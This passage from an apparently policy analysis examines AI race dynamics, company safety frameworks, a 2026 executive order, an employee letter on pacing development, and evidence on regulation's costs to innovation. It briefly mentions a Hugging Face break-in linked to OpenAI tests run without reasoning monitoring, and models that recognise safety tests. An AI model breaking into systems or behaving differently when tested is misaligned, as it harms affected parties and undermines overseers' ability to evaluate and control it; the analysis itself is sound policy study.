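Customers could remove the incentive to rush by paying for safety. If a careful developer kept more than 30% of the business when its rival rushed, instead of 20%, the rival would gain less than $200 million, and rushing would no longer be worthwhile. But customers would have to know which developer had been careful, and they usually can't find out without something like an audit.

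A larger shared penalty would also work. If governments responded to any accident by restricting every developer, and this raised the expected cost to each from $200 million to $350 million, a developer would lose $50 million by rushing. But a careful developer would have to pay for its rival's accident. A penalty that fell only on the developer at fault would give developers the same reason to take care.

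A developer with a large lead is not tempted to rush. A company six months ahead can spend three months on testing and still release first, so rushing wins it no extra business.

Competing repeatedly can help too, because each developer can threaten to rush next time if the other rushes now. Rushing then brings in an extra $100 million once but costs $400 million in every later round, so taking care is the better choice if the chance of another round is always at least 20%. However, the threat only works if developers notice rushing soon enough. If the chance of another round is 50%, it works when noticing takes two rounds but fails when it takes three. The threat also fails if a company expects to win permanently, for instance because its next model will be able to build better ones by itself.

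### A race between several teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

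A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is close to zero, every team drops all its precautions.

The calculation is simplest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

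s = μ/(e·n)

If this is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Once they choose less than that, doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves the level of safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for some example values:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
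|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk of disaster is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and when all capabilities are known, the leader cuts its precautions if a rival is close behind. Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At e = 1 and μ = 10, going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take large risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

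In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to ignorant, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now compare their models on public benchmarks, so their situation is probably closer to the one in the last column.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or e for real companies. The model also has only one race, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release AI models repeatedly and share the market, and their unreleased models can do damage too, as in the break-in at Hugging Face.

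The assumption that safety always slows a team down is also doubtful. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, one commenter argued that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all, and suggested adding a government regulator, which the model lacks. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argues that AI companies are "massively underinvesting" in alignment and would sell more if they did more of it. That may well be true of work that makes a model more reliable, but it is less likely to be true of holding back a finished model, which mainly protects people who aren't customers.

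### Shorter tests and conditional promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers to check its models for safety. Some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises the same report.

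Automated tests can cover in days what used to take people weeks, so less time doesn't always mean worse testing. But some evidence is slow to collect. Anthropic (2026) has supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biology, and explains that stronger models are available before such studies end. A company that waited for the results before each release would fall behind competitors that didn't.

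Four days after the newspaper's report became widely known, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*. It allows OpenAI to lower its requirements for a type of danger if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system that is highly dangerous in that way without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

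Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The conditions prevent a complete race to the bottom between two companies with the same rule, because they can't both keep lowering their standards while each stays stricter than the other. They offer much less protection if the rival has almost no safeguards, since OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be stricter. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the overall risk had increased.

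Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that commitment and separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the more demanding protections are now in the second group.

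Anthropic's main reason was the same as in the payoff table. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

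Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen, so it gave up the promise to avoid a disadvantage it expected but hadn't yet faced. It also did so because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and because it expected the most demanding security standard to require help from governments.

The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote had always let Anthropic relax its restrictions in response to rivals. At first this applied only in an "extreme emergency", but a later version covered any rival about to cross one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. They add that Anthropic had a reason not to admit it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a very expensive pause.

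Williams and Freund initially disliked the change, but came to think it was better to be honest about the limits than to leave in place a promise the company might not keep. They still worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, and in April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). That freedom gives outsiders much less assurance than a promise to pause, because a company under pressure can decide against pausing.

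### The June 2026 executive order

Competition also influenced how much time the US government asked for. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model more widely, first to "trusted partners" that the developer and the government choose together.

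An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing on May 21, reportedly after David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, raised concerns. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. One of BGR's lobbyists called the final version "a minor win for the tech industry", since the government still sets the standards and helps choose who gets early access.

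In the invented example used to find the best delay, waiting three months instead of one saved about $184 million when the work was productive, but one month was better when progress was slow. So the shorter window is a serious loss only if the government's testing reduces harm quickly. The 30 days are also a maximum, and developers can do more testing before or afterwards.

The bigger limitation is that the order makes the review voluntary and rules out using it to create a licensing system. A developer that skips the review can therefore release sooner than one that takes part. Levi and colleagues expect that refusing could hurt a company's chances of winning government contracts, which gives some developers a reason to accept. But Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier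 models* that officials could also use the process against companies in conflict with the administration.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and speed it up so much that people could not understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

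The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to pause or slow down now, or specify the tools, a speed limit or the conditions for using one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories and found that they wanted only the option of a pause.

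Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. Mowshowitz cites a count from the first evening, when 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. People who didn't sign may still have agreed.

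Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, criticized the letter, writing, "It is their company. They could just stop", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the letter understated that danger. He also doubted that better security and oversight could contain an AI that was improving itself.

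In September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow frontier development, and major developers backed it. But White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that policymakers around the world were still struggling to agree on what to do. The US government openly opposed a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that China wouldn't pause, and that if it pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). In the race model, that attitude corresponds to an enmity close to 1.

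### OpenAI slows down alone

On August 18, three weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work on its models, a step the letter's signatories had suggested was very hard for one company to take. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public.

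OpenAI also took on a cost that continues after a pause ends. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for training, and that OpenAI required it for its most capable training runs. A rival without that monitoring could spend the same money on a larger model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

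These decisions show that a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic had already done so in April, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Both cases still fit the payoff table fairly well. Anthropic believed it had a lead. OpenAI had just had a serious accident, which made the consequences of another much easier to imagine, and its pause affected only part of its work for a few weeks.

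OpenAI also risked losing staff. Several of its senior safety people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have quit if the company had not paused. The simple table leaves out this disadvantage of rushing, which matters for a company that depends on a small number of experts.

It is much less clear that one developer could slow down for six months or a year. Within days of GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If he was right, a few weeks had not been enough to fix the underlying problem. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned that week and accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself.

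Anthropic's decision not to pause is hard to interpret. The company may have had better safeguards, or it may have used OpenAI's delay to catch up. OpenAI and other outsiders couldn't check which, so OpenAI couldn't know whether its rival was also taking care.

### Remedies for the race

#### Common legal minimums

A law can keep developers from rushing by requiring the same precautions from everyone. In the payoff example, the expected fine for rushing has to be more than $100 million. If the regulator catches only one rushed release in four, the fine itself has to be more than $400 million. A regulator that can stop a release doesn't need such large fines. The Next Web reports that Amodei has suggested an agency like the one that oversees American aviation, with the power to test frontier models and halt dangerous releases, while Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wants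 a body that reviews models before launch.

Critics suspect that large companies want rules because rules keep out smaller competitors. The concern is reasonable because many compliance costs, such as audit fees, don't shrink with the size of the company. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by covering only the most capable models or the largest developers, as the audit law in Illinois does. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. An exemption becomes risky if a small company acquires a model as dangerous as those of the leading companies.

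The companies' lobbying doesn't clearly support this suspicion. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company that saw audits mainly as a barrier to competitors would have reason to welcome them, though it might still prefer other rules.

#### Liability

Governments could instead make developers pay for the harm they cause. If each rushed release in the example also did an average of $500 million of damage to people outside the industry, holding the developer liable for just over a fifth of that would make rushing unprofitable. Regulators wouldn't have to decide in advance which tests were necessary, and careful companies wouldn't pay for harm caused by careless ones.

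Liability works less well for the worst harms. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and no payment makes up for a catastrophe that kills millions. Victims also have to show which model caused the harm. If an attacker used several models, or one that anyone could download, that could take years or be impossible. A developer that expects to beat its competitors permanently may not care much about a lawsuit five years away.

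#### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can make its safety promises depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic makes three such promises in its 2026 policy. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match them, and delay if necessary. If one competitor adopts a better protection at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

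The first two promises apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. They also depend on strong evidence about rivals, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. If even one competitor is careless, Anthropic may no longer be bound by its promise to match the others.

The effect of promising to match a competitor's protections also depends on where developers start. If two developers are both careful and each promises to stay careful as long as the other does, neither has a reason to rush first. If both start with weak protections and promise to match any improvement, they can keep those weak protections indefinitely without breaking their promises. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy started with strong protections that it could lower, while the new one starts with weaker protections and raises them if other developers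 do or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The new policy therefore needs some developer to strengthen its protections first.

Developers may also have trouble making these promises to each other. An agreement between rivals to hold back products can count as a cartel under competition law. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, listed antitrust among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. A government could solve that problem by approving the agreement or writing the rules itself.

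#### Slowdowns that others can verify

Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, but not whether it is training one or using one internally, so a company could announce a pause and secretly continue. Nolan reports that AI companies want neutral rules, backed by government, with checks that a slowdown is happening and applies to everyone at once. Some experts compare this to nuclear arms control. The highest of the four levels of auditing would include such checks, but it isn't feasible yet.

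Inspections could also create the danger that Armstrong and colleagues described, in which a leader cuts its precautions after seeing how close its rivals are. An inspector who confirms that a training run has stopped may also learn how capable the model had become. The inspector could limit this danger by telling other companies only whether the run had stopped. Inspections also need to detect cheating quickly. In the repeated version of the payoff example, the threat of retaliation stopped working when it took three rounds to notice that someone had cheated.

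#### Developers outside the agreement

Foreign companies and anyone who has already downloaded an open-weight model may ignore American rules. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has argued that an agreement could begin with just the United States and China, which would cover most frontier AI development.

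Without such an agreement, how much common rules disadvantage the developers who follow them depends on how far behind the outsiders are and on what the rules slow down. The best Chinese open-weight model in June trailed the frontier by an estimated four to seven months. If American developers held every finished model for three extra months but kept training new ones, their lead in released models would shrink once, by three months, to between one and four months. If they instead stopped training for three months every year while Chinese developers kept their pace, they would lose their lead in roughly one to two and a half years.

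## Measured costs to innovation

A safety rule can hold back innovation in several ways. Suppose a new rule affects a company building a tutoring program. If the program comes out three months late, students lose three months of use. If the company gives up on it, students lose everything it would have taught them, though nobody can count the programs that were never built. The company might also move its engineers to a product that the rule doesn't cover, and then society loses only the difference in value between the two products. If students buy a similar program from a rival, the company loses the sales but society may lose almost nothing.

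Delays are the easiest of these losses to measure because products delayed in one country are often released on time in another.

### AI models that reached Europe late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. About 41 of them (11%) reached the EU later than the US or not at all, and about 26 (7%) reached the UK later or not at all.

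Those shares combine late models with missing ones, although the losses are very different. In one case, Europeans waited 71 days to use Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's web app while it ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. But European programmers could build products on it from the same day as Americans, and everyone else could use rival chatbots. For 71 days, most people lost the advantage of Claude 3 Opus over the next best model. People in the UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

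The researchers used public sources to judge the main cause of each of 68 cases across the two markets. They tentatively attributed 56 to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially for training on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than those that handle text. The UK has a similar law, but GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models.

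Some of the 56 cases may also have had other causes. Markeviciute (2026) notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that technology companies increasingly cite EU rules as the main reason for late launches. A company whose product isn't ready may prefer that explanation. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, a larger share than any of the other three companies. All four faced the same law, so the difference must come partly from their products and their own choices.

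Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, every publicly released model reached the EU and UK on time. GovAI suggests this is because companies had built up their compliance departments and regulators had clarified the rules. If so, some of the earlier delay was a one-off effect of learning to work with a new law.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release, but its data could hardly have shown such an effect. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so the data cover only the first ten months, and regulators couldn't enforce the duties until August 2026. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports that GovAI's researchers were cautious on this point. When enforcement began, some companies still hadn't published the summaries of training data that the Act requires,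 according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*.

Data protection law is also a poor proxy for the precautions that developers take against dangerous models. Staged releases are a closer match, and GovAI treats them separately from the delays it reports. In early 2026, several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, were released only to selected organisations. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now do more than regulation to prevent Europeans from using frontier AI.

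### Apps that nobody made

The best-known attempt to count missing products concerns the same data protection law, the GDPR. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. It found that after the law took effect in May 2018, over a third of the available apps left the store and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

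A costly new law does more harm to users if it stops apps that would have become popular, not just the least promising ones. This happens when developers can't predict which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues tested for it by counting new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year. The number of these apps fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so many of the missing apps would probably have been popular. Using a model of how people choose between apps, they estimated that users would lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps in the long run. The estimate doesn't include the value of better privacy, which was the purpose of the law.

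Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had removed many of the apps itself. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing copies and apps without a privacy policy. The number of apps in its store fell by almost 117,000 in one day in March 2018, weeks before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no comparable drop that year.

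Google's clean-up is a good explanation for why old apps left its store, but a much weaker one for the fall in new apps, because their number also fell by about half on Apple's store. The GDPR is a plausible cause of the fall on both stores, but it's hard to be sure. The law covers any app that handles EU residents' data, wherever the developer is, so there was no large group of unaffected apps to compare with the affected ones.

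Developers' own accounts support a real but smaller effect. In a 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business and relied on respondents to report their own reasons.

These results apply better to the thousands of small companies that build products on AI models than to the few companies that train frontier models. Nobody can predict which of the small companies' products will succeed, so a rule that deters half of these companies could prevent many useful products. A rule that applies only to the developers of the underlying models would affect the small companies less directly, for example through higher prices or later access.

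### Medical devices and the cost of going first

The first company to make a new kind of product may wait longest for approval, because regulators have little experience with it. Ariel Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to approve the first device of each kind and later ones. The first device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review, which implies waits of roughly 28 months for the first device and 21 months for later ones. Stern roughly estimates that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

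The extra wait had little to do with how novel the technology was. Approval times fell meaningfully once the FDA published objective guidelines, so part of the delay seems to have come from unclear requirements. The FDA could remove that part without dropping the requirements.

This result applies well to AI. OpenAI waited for permission to release GPT-5.6 under a process with no published criteria, and the US government uses a secret benchmark to decide which models qualify for early review. Parts of a hacking test have to stay secret, but the government could publish what kinds of ability it checks for and what would end a delay. The size of the effect is unlikely to be the same for AI. An extra 7.2-month wait for a frontier model would be longer than the estimated lead that American developers had over the best Chinese open-weight model in June.

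Relaxing requirements can also help innovation. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared established types of medical device for which the FDA had relaxed its rules with types for which it hadn't. After the rules were relaxed, companies produced more new technologies and better ones, new competitors entered and the price of procedures fell. Severe injuries and malfunctions did not become more common, and they became less common for mature technologies and where patients could more easily win damages.

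Rogers thinks product standards and the threat of lawsuits took over the role of advance approval. That is good evidence against keeping every check forever, but weaker evidence for skipping checks on a frontier model, because the FDA relaxed its rules for devices that doctors already knew well, and a lawsuit is a poor remedy for a large-scale disaster.

Until 2026, the evidence that stricter medical device rules reduce innovation in Europe came mostly from companies' own accounts, according to the review *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*. The review describes a new economic model in which a longer assessment leaves less time to profit from a device, because a patent's term runs from the day of filing. In the model, three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development work aimed at the EU by about 13%. That number comes from the model's assumptions, and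 nobody has yet tried the policy. AI developers depend more on a lead of a few months than on patents, but a fixed delay uses up that lead in a similar way.

### Faster drug reviews

The FDA's drug reviews provide a test of hurrying, the opposite policy. Critics had long complained that the agency was too slow, and in 1992 it agreed to set deadlines for its reviews in return for fees from drug companies. It then approved many drugs just before their deadlines.

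Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, found that drugs approved shortly before FDA deadlines later had more safety problems. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later received the most severe type of warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so a few errors in the data could change the comparison a lot. Carpenter had already raised the 5% figure from 3% after the FDA pointed out mistakes.

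Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which covered more years and more kinds of safety problem. They suspect that a shortage of time most affects the last stage of review, which includes discussing warnings and how to manage a drug's risks. But *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, used corrected data, included other possible explanations, and found a link that was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer. Still, harm from deadlines remains plausible but unproven.

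Regulators can speed up a process without rushing it. Under the FDA's breakthrough programme, officials work more closely with the makers of promising drugs. Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, found that the programme shortened clinical development by 23%, led to simpler trials and did not change how safe the drugs turned out to be.

*Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* seems to contradict this, but faster review can't explain all its results. Among 260 new drugs, those in the breakthrough programme had their first safety action in about a tenth of the time it took for other drugs, other things being equal. But drugs that had spent more than 400 days in review also had theirs much sooner, in about a sixth of the time. Some drugs may be riskier, or regulators may watch them more closely.

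The deadline studies give reason to worry about fixed testing periods for AI, such as the 30 days in the June executive order. Testers who find something strange on day 28 will be under pressure to explain it away. The breakthrough programme suggests a better way to save time: evaluators and developers can agree early on which tests matter. However, the FDA can learn from safety reports after a drug goes on sale, while records of harm from AI are much less complete.

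### French companies that stay small

Some companies respond to a rule by avoiding it. In France, many labour regulations apply once a company has 50 employees. It must then create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses data on French companies and their patents to test whether rules that apply from 50 employees discourage innovation. The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below that threshold. Since companies of that size might differ in other ways, the paper also examines what happened when demand grew in a company's export markets. Companies normally innovate more when demand grows, but those just below the threshold responded much less, since hiring more people would have brought them under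 the rules.

Aghion and colleagues fitted a model to these data and estimated that, across the whole economy, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, which would lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. These national estimates depend on the model, whereas the drop near the threshold was observed in the data.

The loss was limited to incremental patents. A company that has to cross the 50-employee threshold anyway has a reason to try something big enough to carry it well past that point. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* describes the opposite under the GDPR, with companies moving from radical to incremental work. The results may differ because the French rules are costly but clear, whereas companies weren't sure what the GDPR allowed and so avoided anything unfamiliar.

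AI laws often have thresholds too, because lawmakers want to spare small developers. The French results suggest that some companies would stay just below the threshold, for instance by training a slightly smaller model. That would matter little for the leading developers, which are far above any likely threshold, but it could matter more for companies trying to catch up, and the leaders' customers would then have fewer alternatives.

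### What a week's delay costs a developer

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough estimate of how much a frontier developer loses by waiting. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, about 47% more than in the second, which works out to about $1.3 billion a week.

A week's delay to one model costs far less, because customers keep paying for the older ones. Average weekly revenue rose by about $0.4 billion from one quarter to the next. If the delay made all of the company's growth arrive a week late, the company would lose roughly that amount over a quarter. Some of the growth would have happened without the new model, as existing customers found more uses for the old ones, and some customers would only postpone their purchases. The halves in the last two rows of the table are invented, because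 the published accounts don't separate these effects.

| Assumption | Revenue lost through a week's delay |
|---|---|
| The company sells nothing for a week | $1.3 billion |
| Older models keep selling, but all growth comes a week late | $0.4 billion |
| Only half of the growth depends on the new model | $0.2 billion |
| Customers also make half of the missing purchases later | $0.1 billion |

Even the last figure is revenue, not profit. Anthropic made an operating loss in the quarter. With fewer sales it would have spent less on running its models, though it would still have had to pay for computing it had already ordered. But a delay could cost more than the table shows if large customers switched to a rival and stayed, or if the company remained a week behind in later quarters.

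The recall of Claude Fable 5 gives some idea of how much older models help when a newer one is unavailable. Users had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June, yet Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about 144% higher than in the previous quarter. Revenue might have been higher still without the recall, but most customers evidently kept buying from Anthropic.

A loss of $100 million a week is more than four times the cost of delay in the earlier example. If the expected harm were still $1 billion, the best delay would fall from 3.2 months to a little over a week. But the calculation should use society's loss, which may be smaller or larger than the developer's. A developer with this much revenue also has more users, so the expected harm from a bad release is probably higher too.

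### Fixed costs and small companies

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated what the rules for high-risk systems would cost. For an average system worth about €170,000, the supplier would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have its compliance verified, a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. An organisation using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

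These forecasts came from the body that wanted the law, years before anyone had to comply. The oversight figure looks low. At €40 an hour, it pays for 30 to 50 minutes of review per working day, which may be enough for a system that makes a few decisions a day but not for one that sorts thousands of job applications.

Fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. A basic audit of a frontier developer might cost up to $600,000. Anthropic brings in that much revenue in about five minutes, but for a start-up with revenue of $10 million a year, the same audit would cost 6% of annual revenue.

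Medical studies show that regulation can weigh most heavily on small and inexperienced companies. Stern found that small companies were less likely to bring out the first device of a new kind. In Rogers's study, smaller and less experienced companies gained most when the FDA relaxed its rules, and the breakthrough programme for drugs also affected less experienced companies most. Brookings adds that uncertainty about rules discourages small companies in particular, because waiting is often sensible when an investment can't be undone.

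Surveys of AI companies are less reliable. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Rachyl Jones, 2025) describes one by The App Association, a trade group. Nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, but so did 44% of small American ones. If the two groups are otherwise alike, stricter European rules account for only the roughly 16-point gap. The companies also had an incentive to blame regulation, and the figures don't show how long the delays were.

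Small companies may also ignore the rules. In *Stuck in translation*, an interview study of digital health, some people argued that drug companies' caution makes the field less responsible because it leaves more of the work to start-ups with weaker checks. The head of one start-up had heard from others that it was best to avoid heavily regulated routes. Moving work from careful companies to careless ones would be a serious drawback of strict rules. So far this is an argument from people in the industry, without a measurement of how much work has moved.

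### What developers lose without precautions

Skipping a precaution can also delay a product. OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in without monitoring the models' reasoning. Monitoring might have prevented the break-in and the training pause that followed. The UK AI Security Institute lost time in the same way when it had to suspend its most dangerous hacking tests.

These delays are documented, but two cases can't show how often a precaution is worth taking. That would require counting the developers who skipped the same precaution and had no accident. The recall of Fable 5 is even weaker evidence because it may have been an overreaction to a minor jailbreak.

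Customers may also hold back when they can't tell whether a product is safe. A hospital that wants a reliable model may refuse all of them if it can't identify the reliable one. Brundage and colleagues make this argument for external audits. The argument is sensible, and required testing can create value by giving buyers information they couldn't collect themselves. But measuring the effect would require comparing sales or use with and without an audit, and the case for frontier AI still rests on reasoning rather than such a comparison.

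After the GDPR took effect, new apps had more users on average. Janßen and colleagues think the likelier reason is that higher costs led developers to launch only apps they expected to have many users, rather than that people felt safer installing apps.

There is better evidence that some safety work improves products. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to do what users wanted. People preferred answers from the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Claude Code's automatic check, which caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did, also spares programmers from approving each command. In both cases the work made the product more useful to paying customers, who have much less reason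 to pay for a filter that stops someone else from designing a weapon.

Some economists argue that rules can encourage innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite Porter and Van der Linde, who argue this for environmental regulation, and Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, who found more innovation in US states after those states strengthened protection against dismissal. Employees may share ideas more freely when their employer can't fire them and keep the profits. Aghion and colleagues found that French labour rules reduced innovation, so even within labour law the effect depends on what the rule does. A rule that made it safe for AI researchers to report flaws might work like the American ones, while a rule that applied only once a company reached a fixed size could work like the French ones.

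## Using the four strategies together

The four strategies limit different harms, so a developer that uses only the one with the strongest evidence will leave some dangers unaddressed. The evidence ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Strategy | Harm it reaches best | Evidence that it reduces harm | Main way of failing | Main cost | Help after a release nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
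| Slower or staged release | Misuse by outsiders, especially where defenders can make repairs | Weak: individual cases and patch counts | Nobody uses the time well, or the danger is inside the company | Lost use and revenue | None from further delay, though earlier repairs keep their value |
| Robustness testing | Misuse through jailbreaks; mistakes that testers can foresee | Moderate: it finds flaws, but its effect on harm is unclear | The tests leave out the failure that matters, or the model recognises them | Computing and expert time; false positives from the resulting filters | A warning to others, but fixes don't reach downloaded copies |
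| External audit | Broken rules and false claims, including about internal use | Good for factory pollution, thin for frontier AI | Auditors see too little, or nobody acts on what they find | Staff time; lost use if the release waits | Little for that model, more for the next one |
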